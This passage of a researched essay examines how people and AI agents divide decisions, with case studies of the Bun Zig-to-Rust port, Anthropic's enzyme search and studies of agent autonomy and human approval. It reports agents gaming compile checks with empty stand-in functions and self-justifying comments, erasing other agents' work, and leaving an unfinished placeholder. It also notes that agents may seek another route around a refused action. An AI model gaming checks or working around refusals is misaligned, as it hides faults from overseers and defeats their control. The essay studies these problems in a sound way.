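When Anthropic changed the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, themselves. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in ten may be acceptable when a missed command would at worst lose an afternoon's work, but not when it could erase customers' records. The user may also know something that is not in the session, such as that a colleague is still using an old table. Many practitioners already set similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56 percent said they would never give an agent full administrative access to a computer, and some interviewees ruled out production systems altogether.

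The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that ordinary prompts are a poor way to do this. If a production change is the sixtieth request of the afternoon and appears as a single line of code, the developer will probably approve it. Automatic review can help by removing the other 59. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take a person more than six and a half hours. With only three requests, a person could spend ten minutes on each, checking which database the command affects, how many records it will change and whether a backup exists.

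Claude Code applies most permission rules before its classifier, so a team can leave auto mode on and still require a person's approval for commands that change production. For refusals, Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a production table probably does not want it to empty the table some other way, but an agent whose job is to find another route may try that unless the refusal also rules out the approach.

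## One engineer directing many agents

Approving commands is a small part of supervising many agents on one project. Somebody also has to decide what to build, how to divide the work and when the result is good enough. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used about 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

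Most of what follows comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He created Bun and knows it well, but he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the rewrite.

### How Sumner set up the work

Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes came from memory-management mistakes that Rust's compiler can catch. Sumner first decided to translate the whole program to Rust at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old so that his team could still maintain it.

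Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents wrote a second document on how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The agents worked in about 50 workflows, which are scripts that run agents in a loop. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

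| Kind of decision | Who or what made it in the Bun port |
|---|---|
| Goals | Sumner: the same program in Rust |
| Limits | Sumner, through rules in the workflows |
| Plans | Sumner, after discussion with Claude |
| Assignment of agents to tasks | The workflows, which split the work by file, component or failing test |
| Routine steps | The agents |
| Exceptions | Reviewing agents for single bugs; Sumner for faults that kept recurring |
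| Irreversible acts | The agents at first, until Sumner banned commands that could discard work |
| Stopping | Sumner, who interrupted workflows to change them |
| Acceptance of the finished result | The tests, then Sumner |

### Fixing the instructions instead of the code

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to interfere with one another. They all shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands, and later divided the agents among four copies of the project.

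When Sumner asked for every component to pass Rust's compiler, some agents achieved this by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Written rules were not always enough. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, so Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

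In each case he changed the conditions under which all the agents worked and left them to fix the individual errors. These decisions were effective because he had read enough of the output to recognise a pattern, and his change altered what the agents did next. The method depends on faults that repeat, since a supervisor can't see a pattern in an error that one agent makes once, in one file.

### What Sumner read and what the tests missed

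The port added just over a million lines, so reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night. Sumner instead spent most of his time reading the workflows' output. He also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old code and the new, and compared "a lot of the code" himself, though he does not say how much.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests to decide whether to accept the code. There are about 60,000 of them on Linux, and they make nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first run on the project's build servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the code on 14 May.

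By July the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced. One came from a placeholder number that an agent had entered with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The agent had in effect postponed a decision, and neither review nor testing caught the omission.

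Sumner treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. He said he was not yet confident enough to release the port when he merged it. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. Bun itself still had no stable release of the Rust version then. Delaying the stable release left time to find faults that the tests had missed, although Claude Code's users were already running the code.

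### Why an existing program makes the job easier

A new product needs thousands of small decisions about what it should do, but in a port, the old program has already settled nearly all of them. The goal can be as short as "the same as before" because Bun's half a million lines of Zig code supply the detail. If an agent does not know how Bun should handle an empty file, it can read that code.

Similarly, the test suite let Sumner accept or reject the agents' work thousands of times without deciding again what counted as correct. The people who wrote the tests over the preceding years had already decided that. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they check the program's behaviour from outside and work equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

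The empty functions show how much the choice of check matters. Agents could pass a compile check with code that did nothing, but the full test suite ruled out most such shortcuts. Even a good suite covers only what its writers thought to test, and somebody must make sure that agents don't pass it by deleting tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Other rewrites have relied on the same advantage. In *Grit*, Chacon describes using agents to rewrite Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, in Rust. The result passes Git's entire test suite.

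GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent involved more people than Sumner's project and moved more slowly. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer drove most of the work with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, while Sumner's would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

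GitHub's pace was roughly 7,500 lines a day, about a twelfth of Bun's. Ten colleagues could conceivably have reviewed all of it by reading 750 lines a day each. But we can't tell from the pace or the bill how much the team did read, or which decisions the leading engineer kept, so this case is much weaker evidence than Bun of how humans and agents divide decisions.

People may need to be more involved in planning when the task is less well defined. GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026) is an engineer's account of a different project, in which one change added nearly 29,000 lines in under three days. The engineer found that agents handled well-scoped problems well but needed guidance on complex ones, and got better results by thinking a problem through with the agent before it changed any code. This is one person's experience, though it fits the high rate at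 which Claude Code users send plans back.

### A search with no test suite

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result from its biology group, which had asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The project had no old program to copy. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search ran. The group supplied one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked in pairs, with one doing a task and the other checking it, and could add tasks to the list themselves.

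In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. An agent reading the raw DNA beside the enzyme's gene had noticed a repeating pattern somewhat like the one that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART.

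People chose the goal and judged the reports, while agents decided almost everything in between, including which candidates to discard. A scientist who reads 19 reports can reject a bad one but can't rescue a good candidate that the agents dropped earlier.

Deciding whether to accept the agents' work was also much harder than in the Bun port, because the agents had no test for whether ART was new or important. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they do not know what the system does. Some biologists argue that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy and that the real discovery is working out its function, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

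### The dispute over who guided the search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, supports this with transcripts of the agents' sessions. It reports that Claude recognised the unusual repeats by examining the DNA directly.

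Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubted that account. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied these enzymes for four years without publishing.

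Mestre raised two possible explanations. The first was that Anthropic had trained Claude on his team's conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. The second, which Mestre thought likelier, was that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. He did not allege deliberate copying (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

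Anthropic's own statements leave some room for that second explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares them. The announcement limits the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work", while chief executive Dario Amodei credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. According to the technical report, the first of two phases of computer work ran without human intervention, but in the second "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

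These statements are compatible if the Claude agents found ART in the first phase and people directed only the follow-up, by deciding which questions to ask about it. Mestre's suspicion would be right only if people guided the agents earlier, either during the 21.5 hours or through the wording of the brief. Nothing published so far shows that they did, but the account that they didn't comes mainly from Anthropic.

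Different records would settle different parts of the dispute.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did anyone intervene during the search? | A complete, time-stamped log of human messages, edits and restarts |
| How far did the brief steer the agents? | The exact brief, its earlier drafts and the results of any earlier runs |
| Who singled out ART? | All 19 reports as the agents filed them, with the reviewers' notes |
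| Who chose the later analyses? | The authors' messages to Claude in the second phase |
| Did the Copenhagen conversations play a part? | Records of the training data and of access to user conversations |

Earlier drafts of the brief matter because a run can depend heavily on people even if no one intervenes during it. If scientists had tried ten briefs and kept the one that produced something interesting, they would have made an important choice before the final run began. An outside group could also rerun the brief several times, with small changes in wording, and count how often the agents reported ART.

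In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz works out the phases of the Bun port from its public log of code changes. The log shows what changed and when, but it doesn't include Sumner's prompts, so his own account remains the main evidence of which changes he ordered.

### How many agents one person runs

Most of Long and colleagues' interviewees at Microsoft Research ran a handful of sessions at once, and Superset considers five to seven agents reliable. Sixty-four agents, or 949, sounds like far more than either.

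The figures count different things. Long's interviewees dealt with each session themselves. Sumner had at most four workflows to follow, which is within the interviewees' range. Inside each workflow, a script assigned work to 16 agents, and other agents corrected them. The fan-out formula would also count the workflows that need attention, not the agents inside them.

The enzyme search used 949 sessions over the whole run. If each had lasted an hour, about 44 would have been active at any moment. According to Anthropic, people came back only to read the reports, so nobody was supervising the sessions in the usual sense while they ran.

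The limiting factor also varies. Superset says it is human review, and the Microsoft interviews suggest it is attention. Sumner had moved most of the review to tests and other agents, and then ran short of disk space and disk speed. He still had to find the recurring faults himself, and might have found fewer of them with eight workflows than with four.

The evidence for small numbers of agents comes from an interview study and a vendor's report. The evidence for large numbers is anecdotal, since the people who ran each project also described it, and neither project included a comparison with fewer agents. In the Bun project, one expert with a thorough test suite directed 64 agents to a usable result, but this doesn't establish that 64 was the best number or that an engineer with weaker tests could direct even ten.

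## Which decisions stay with people across the cases

In all eight cases, people set the goals and the limits, and in seven of them machines take the routine steps. Who makes the other decisions varies much more. In the table below, "human" means that a person, not necessarily the supervisor, makes the decision, and "shared" means that people and machines each make part of it. E means there is evidence that the human part is effective, N means there is evidence that it is nominal, and E/N means there is evidence of both. No letter means the evidence does not settle whether the human part is effective or nominal, and a question mark means it is unclear who decides.

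| Kind of decision | Drones | Swarm | Patriot | Air traffic | Trading | Robotaxis | Coding agents | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Limits | Human | Human | Human | Human, E | Human, E/N | Human, E | Human, E | Human, E |
| Plans | Human | Human | Human | Shared, E | Human | Machine | Shared, E | Human, E |
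| Assignment of agents to tasks | Human | Shared, E | ? | Shared, E | Shared | Machine | Shared | Machine |
| Routine steps | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Exceptions | Human, E/N | Shared, E | Human, N | Shared, E | Shared, N | Shared, E/N | Shared | Shared, E |
| Irreversible acts | Shared, E/N | Human | Human, N | Machine | Shared, N | Machine | Shared, N | Shared, E |
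| Stopping | Human | Human, E | ? | Human, E | Shared, E/N | Shared, E | Shared, E | Human, E |
| Acceptance of the finished result | ? | Human, E | ? | ? | Human | Human | Human, E | Shared, E |

Several columns combine different arrangements. The drone column covers all four versions of the software. The air traffic column describes NASA's maximum level of automation. For irreversible acts, it uses TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, because TCAS gives orders seconds before a possible collision. The coding-agent column describes automatic review, but its N comes from tests of manual prompts.

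Someone other than the supervisor often sets the machines' goal. Commanders chose the drones' mission, airlines file the flight plans and passengers pick the robotaxis' destinations. A system can therefore be under human direction even when its supervisor has no say in its goal.

Evidence that people decided effectively is most common for stopping and setting limits. All five entries marked only N are for exceptions or irreversible acts. In these entries, a person approves or dismisses something a machine shows on a screen, such as Patriot's false missile, Citigroup's 711 warnings or a coding agent's next command. NASA's controllers handled exceptions better because they had minutes to think and could test an alternative, and Sumner handled irreversible acts better by banning commands that could discard work instead of judging each one.

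The Patriot and trading entries probably make approval look worse than it usually is, because they come from accident inquiries, which examine the approvals that failed. Regulators don't write reports about traders who cancel a mistaken order at the second pop-up.

### Comparing simulated and real cases

The drone and air traffic results come mostly from simulations, and the swarm exercise mixed real and virtual robots in a staged mission. In a simulation, researchers know about every problem that occurs and can count how many of them people miss. Companies running real systems seldom publish their miss rates, and Waymo declined to. But participants in a simulation lose nothing when they make a mistake, and the designers decide how often problems occur.

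That second choice can change the result a lot. Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. Anthropic's paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine ones, and 86 percent of them missed it. Error rates from different columns of the table are therefore not comparable. Comparisons within one setting are safer. For example, Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as commands.

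### Four explanations

The time available for a decision explains some of the table. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a process if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. TCAS and a robotaxi's emergency braking fit this rule. The Patriot crew is an exception, because people kept a decision they had about a minute to make. Law does not obviously explain the exception, since even the current US directive does not require a person to approve each shot. People also hand over decisions that are not urgent. A second model now answers most of a coding agent's permission requests, even though the agent can wait all night for an answer.

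Another possible pattern, that people keep rare decisions and lose repeated ones, fits trading but not NASA's earlier simulation. A trader enters one parent order, and software sends the many child orders. In the simulation, controllers still sent about one clearance a minute in each sector, often for scheduling, while a program they could not switch off handled last-minute conflicts.

Frequency is more useful for predicting whether a human decision is effective, but a rare decision also has to look different from the others. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. A plan and a dangerous command are both rare, but the plan looks different from everything else the developer has to approve, while the command looks like the sixty harmless ones before it.

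Reversibility influences rules and advice more than it influences how systems actually divide the work. The Patriot launch fits the idea that people keep decisions nobody can undo, as does Anthropic's advice that users themselves review changes to production systems. Trading does not fit, because software makes nearly all of a firm's trades even though the firm cannot cancel them once they are completed.

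Irreversible actions may be few enough for people to examine properly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million agent actions from its customers' systems and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That would leave a person eight actions to check in every 1,000. But a model judged each action in isolation, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where earlier versions are often recoverable. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, practitioners increasingly debate whether people need to review every change or only the risky ones.

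The last explanation is that people keep the decisions they will be blamed for. At NASA's moderate level of automation, controllers were responsible for every conflict and rejected more than half of the software's solutions. At the maximum level, where the rules partly relieved them of that responsibility, they blocked the software in only 7 percent of conflicts. The tools and the traffic also differed between the levels, so responsibility may not explain the difference. Developers are a clearer counterexample because they generally have to answer for their code, yet most Claude Code users have at some point switched off some or all of its permission prompts.

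Eight hand-picked cases cannot separate these explanations, partly because the causes occur together. Child orders, for example, are both urgent and numerous. On this evidence, time best explains which decisions people have to give up. Frequency, together with whether the important cases stand out, best explains which of the remaining decisions are effective. Responsibility is better at explaining which decisions people ask for than which ones they get.

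### Wanting a decision, having to make it and making it well

Some controllers in NASA's earlier simulation wanted to go back to resolving last-minute conflicts themselves, since the software handled these badly. The system's rules didn't allow it, and the controllers could not have done it well alone because they could hardly have spotted the conflicts without the software. Knight's chief executive, by contrast, had to certify controls every year without the information to judge them.

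With coding agents, no outside rule settles who makes most of the decisions, so the division depends on users' habits and the product's design. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

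Users may make many planning decisions partly because the agent brings them those decisions, and not only because they prefer to make them. In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35 percent of stops, compared with 11 percent to get approval for an action.

People who make a decision don't always make it well. The model also rated how much users seemed to know about their task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar value, but both ratings came from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

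Experienced users also approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. Some of the rise in interruptions probably occurs because someone who approves every action can refuse one instead of interrupting.

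Even a carefully reviewed plan gives a person limited control over what an agent does next. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent departs from the plan, the developer's decision applies to work the agent never does.

### What people lose when they hand decisions over

Bainbridge argued that automation makes the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets less practice than before, but needs more skill than usual because they have to take over when something is already wrong.

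Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. Monitoring does not provide this knowledge. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check them as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

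She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Similarly, two of NASA's controllers sometimes blocked the software because they had nothing else to do. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

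Later experiments tested part of this argument. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and others combined 18 studies. With more automation, people and machines together performed better on routine work, and workload fell. But people had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

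The losses were greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. This finding comes from an after-the-fact comparison of six studies, including Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, so it does not independently support the drone column. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is consistent with the finding. In its experiment with simulated aircraft, pilots who kept the final decision to release weapons responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. This does not show that they made better decisions about when to fire.

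Most of the 18 studies used students, and results from professionals are less clear. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full control room simulator. Situation awareness rose with automation, and crews with more automation did not handle failures any worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation being tested, which guided crews through procedures, never failed. The fault was a plant valve that did not close, and working automation might well help people deal with that. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. The operators' own ratings of whether they felt out of touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect. These are strong reasons not to treat the experiment as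 a refutation, but they do not show that the effect occurs in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains an open question.

Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier objected more broadly that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from simple tasks cannot predict performance in complex ones. If they are right, the laboratory results are a poor guide to a project like the Bun port. The general link between awareness and performance has wider support. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between the two.

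### Evidence that supervisors lose skill

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopies in which AI marks possible growths on the camera images of the bowel. The doctor still examines the images and makes the decisions, so this involves less delegation than supervising coding agents.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study did not use random assignment, so differences in patients or season between the two periods could explain some of the fall. According to Scientific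 American, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant exposure to AI leaves doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it.

A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. The difference between their first and last rates was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

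The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they counted different growths and the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though it covered only six people. Lasting loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk but has not been established.

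For programmers, the better evidence is about skills they never acquire. In a randomised trial, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete a task with an unfamiliar Python library. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and those who coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a supervisor needs to recognise and diagnose faulty code. People who used the assistant to explain ideas scored much better than those who let it write everything, but these groups were tiny and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The trial tested one short task and did not measure lasting skill.

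Employers have a reason to give workers a less active role. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of a firm with improving AI. When workers' unaided output is worse than the AI's, involving them more actively lowers output today but builds skill that the firm may need when the AI fails. That skill becomes harder to maintain as failures become rarer.

Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Sumner is in a similar position to those operators, because he wrote Bun's first line of Zig in April 2021, five years before he directed agents to replace the Zig code. That experience probably helped him recognise when many agents were making the same mistake. An engineer who has only supervised agents might give the same instructions but be unable to judge the result, a danger that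 *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes.

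## Measuring how autonomous a deployed agent is

A company may not be able to tell from its records whether an engineer can still judge the agents' work, because an engineer who can't still has agents assigned and still clicks "approve". To find out, the company needs a measure of deployed autonomy, which is how much an agent in actual use decides without a person, but most published figures measure something else.

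People usually measure an agent's capability, or what it can do in a test, as a substitute for its autonomy. But one company may let a model change a live database overnight, while another has an engineer approve every command from the same model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore treats autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately from capability. It also separates autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised, has high autonomy and a very narrow range of actions.

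Anthropic argues that an agent's autonomy comes from the model, the user and the product together. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may turn off approvals, and the product sets the default. Tests before release cannot show how the three will combine.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study is one of the largest attempts to measure deployed autonomy directly. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into whole sessions. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only in that one product. Claude did most of the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers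 from reading the underlying data.

The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from just under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell to about 42. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it.

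Turn length is a rough guide to autonomy because it measures time, not decisions. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing the agent's decisions. A slow set of tests would lengthen the turn, again without changing the decisions.

The study also found the shift described earlier, in which experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the drop in approvals may just be people adjusting their settings. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

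Anthropic's lists of why Claude stopped and why people interrupted it make it less clear that more interruptions mean closer monitoring.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other help with diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
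| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Only the first group of interruptions clearly includes people catching mistakes. Someone who loses patience with a slow agent raises the interruption rate just as much as someone who stops it from deleting a file. The study also doesn't record when people should have interrupted but didn't.

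Among the tool calls from other companies' software, 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

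Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. The estimates could also miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Being "involved in some way" requires much less than making an effective decision.

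The sample has other limits. It gives extra weight to software engineering, because an agent that makes 1,000 calls counts a thousand times as much as an agent that makes one. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and the data covers only Claude.

### Do people give agents less autonomy than they could?

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. One piece of evidence was an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest Claude Code turns lasted only about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the estimate is based on a person's working time, while the 42 minutes are the agent's. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, so this gap alone is weak evidence of how much autonomy users withhold.

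Anthropic's internal figures are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and a session it counted as a success could still contain a fault that nobody noticed.

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from open-source developers, turn lengths were similar to those Anthropic reported, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. But Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The two groups of users differ, and the definitions of a stop may differ too, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on an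 agent to notice when it needs a person.

Anthropic's June study, which attributed most planning decisions to users and most execution decisions to Claude, also counted the actions each user prompt set off. The average was about ten, with about eight when users kept most execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most planning decisions. This count comes closer to measuring delegation than turn length does, but the study left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the most autonomous part.

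Product changes can also make a trend harder to interpret. Anthropic began making automatic review the default in August 2026, so a rising share of sessions without manual approval no longer shows that users are choosing to trust the agent more.

### Inspecting an agent's code

Researchers can rate an agent's autonomy without watching anyone use it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues inspected orchestration code, the software that passes a model's output to its tools and to other agents. They rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for such software, on five attributes: what actions the agent can take, what environment it runs in, how agents interact, when they consult a person, and what the user can see.

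Much of an agent's autonomy depends on its settings. In AutoGen, a developer sets "human_input_mode" to "always", "terminate" or "never". With "never", the agent does not wait for anyone once it has started. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute, and eight got it for actions because they could run arbitrary code.

The method is inexpensive and doesn't require running a possibly dangerous agent. It can also show how much defaults matter, since most of the developers had kept AutoGen's. But agreement among the three raters was only 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools.

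Code also cannot show what the person does when the agent asks. Even under the "always" setting, if a developer has added an automatic reply, the agent carries on after a delay unless the person objects in time. An agent that consults its user at every step may also be directing other agents that never do, so an auditor who checked only the first agent's setting would record close supervision.

### Levels based on the user's role

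Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the research and calls on the agent for help, such as summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares the tasks and can take over its work |
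| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and findings, but cannot take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies a password or confirms a choice when the agent cannot go on without it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

One proposal is for an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration in turn until it reached a set success rate. The agent's level would depend on the least help it needed to reach that rate.

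This procedure records how the agent and a user interact, which code inspection cannot do. But the user in the test is standing by to help, unlike a developer supervising thirty other agents. The test measures the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed, which may be more or less than it gets in use.

Rating an agent at a single level also hides differences between decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which applied these levels to 30 agents, found that autonomy can vary substantially within one product. For example, the same Claude Code user may be a collaborator on the plan, an observer of file edits and an approver of changes to a live system.

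"Approver" may be the most misleading role name. Mitchell and colleagues object that role-based levels overlook the mental work each role requires. An approver must assess each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state. Feng and colleagues themselves list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. They also point out that a level 4 agent carries similar risks to a level 5 agent if one click from a user lets it do what the level 5 agent does alone.

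### Task lengths, staffing ratios and intervention rates

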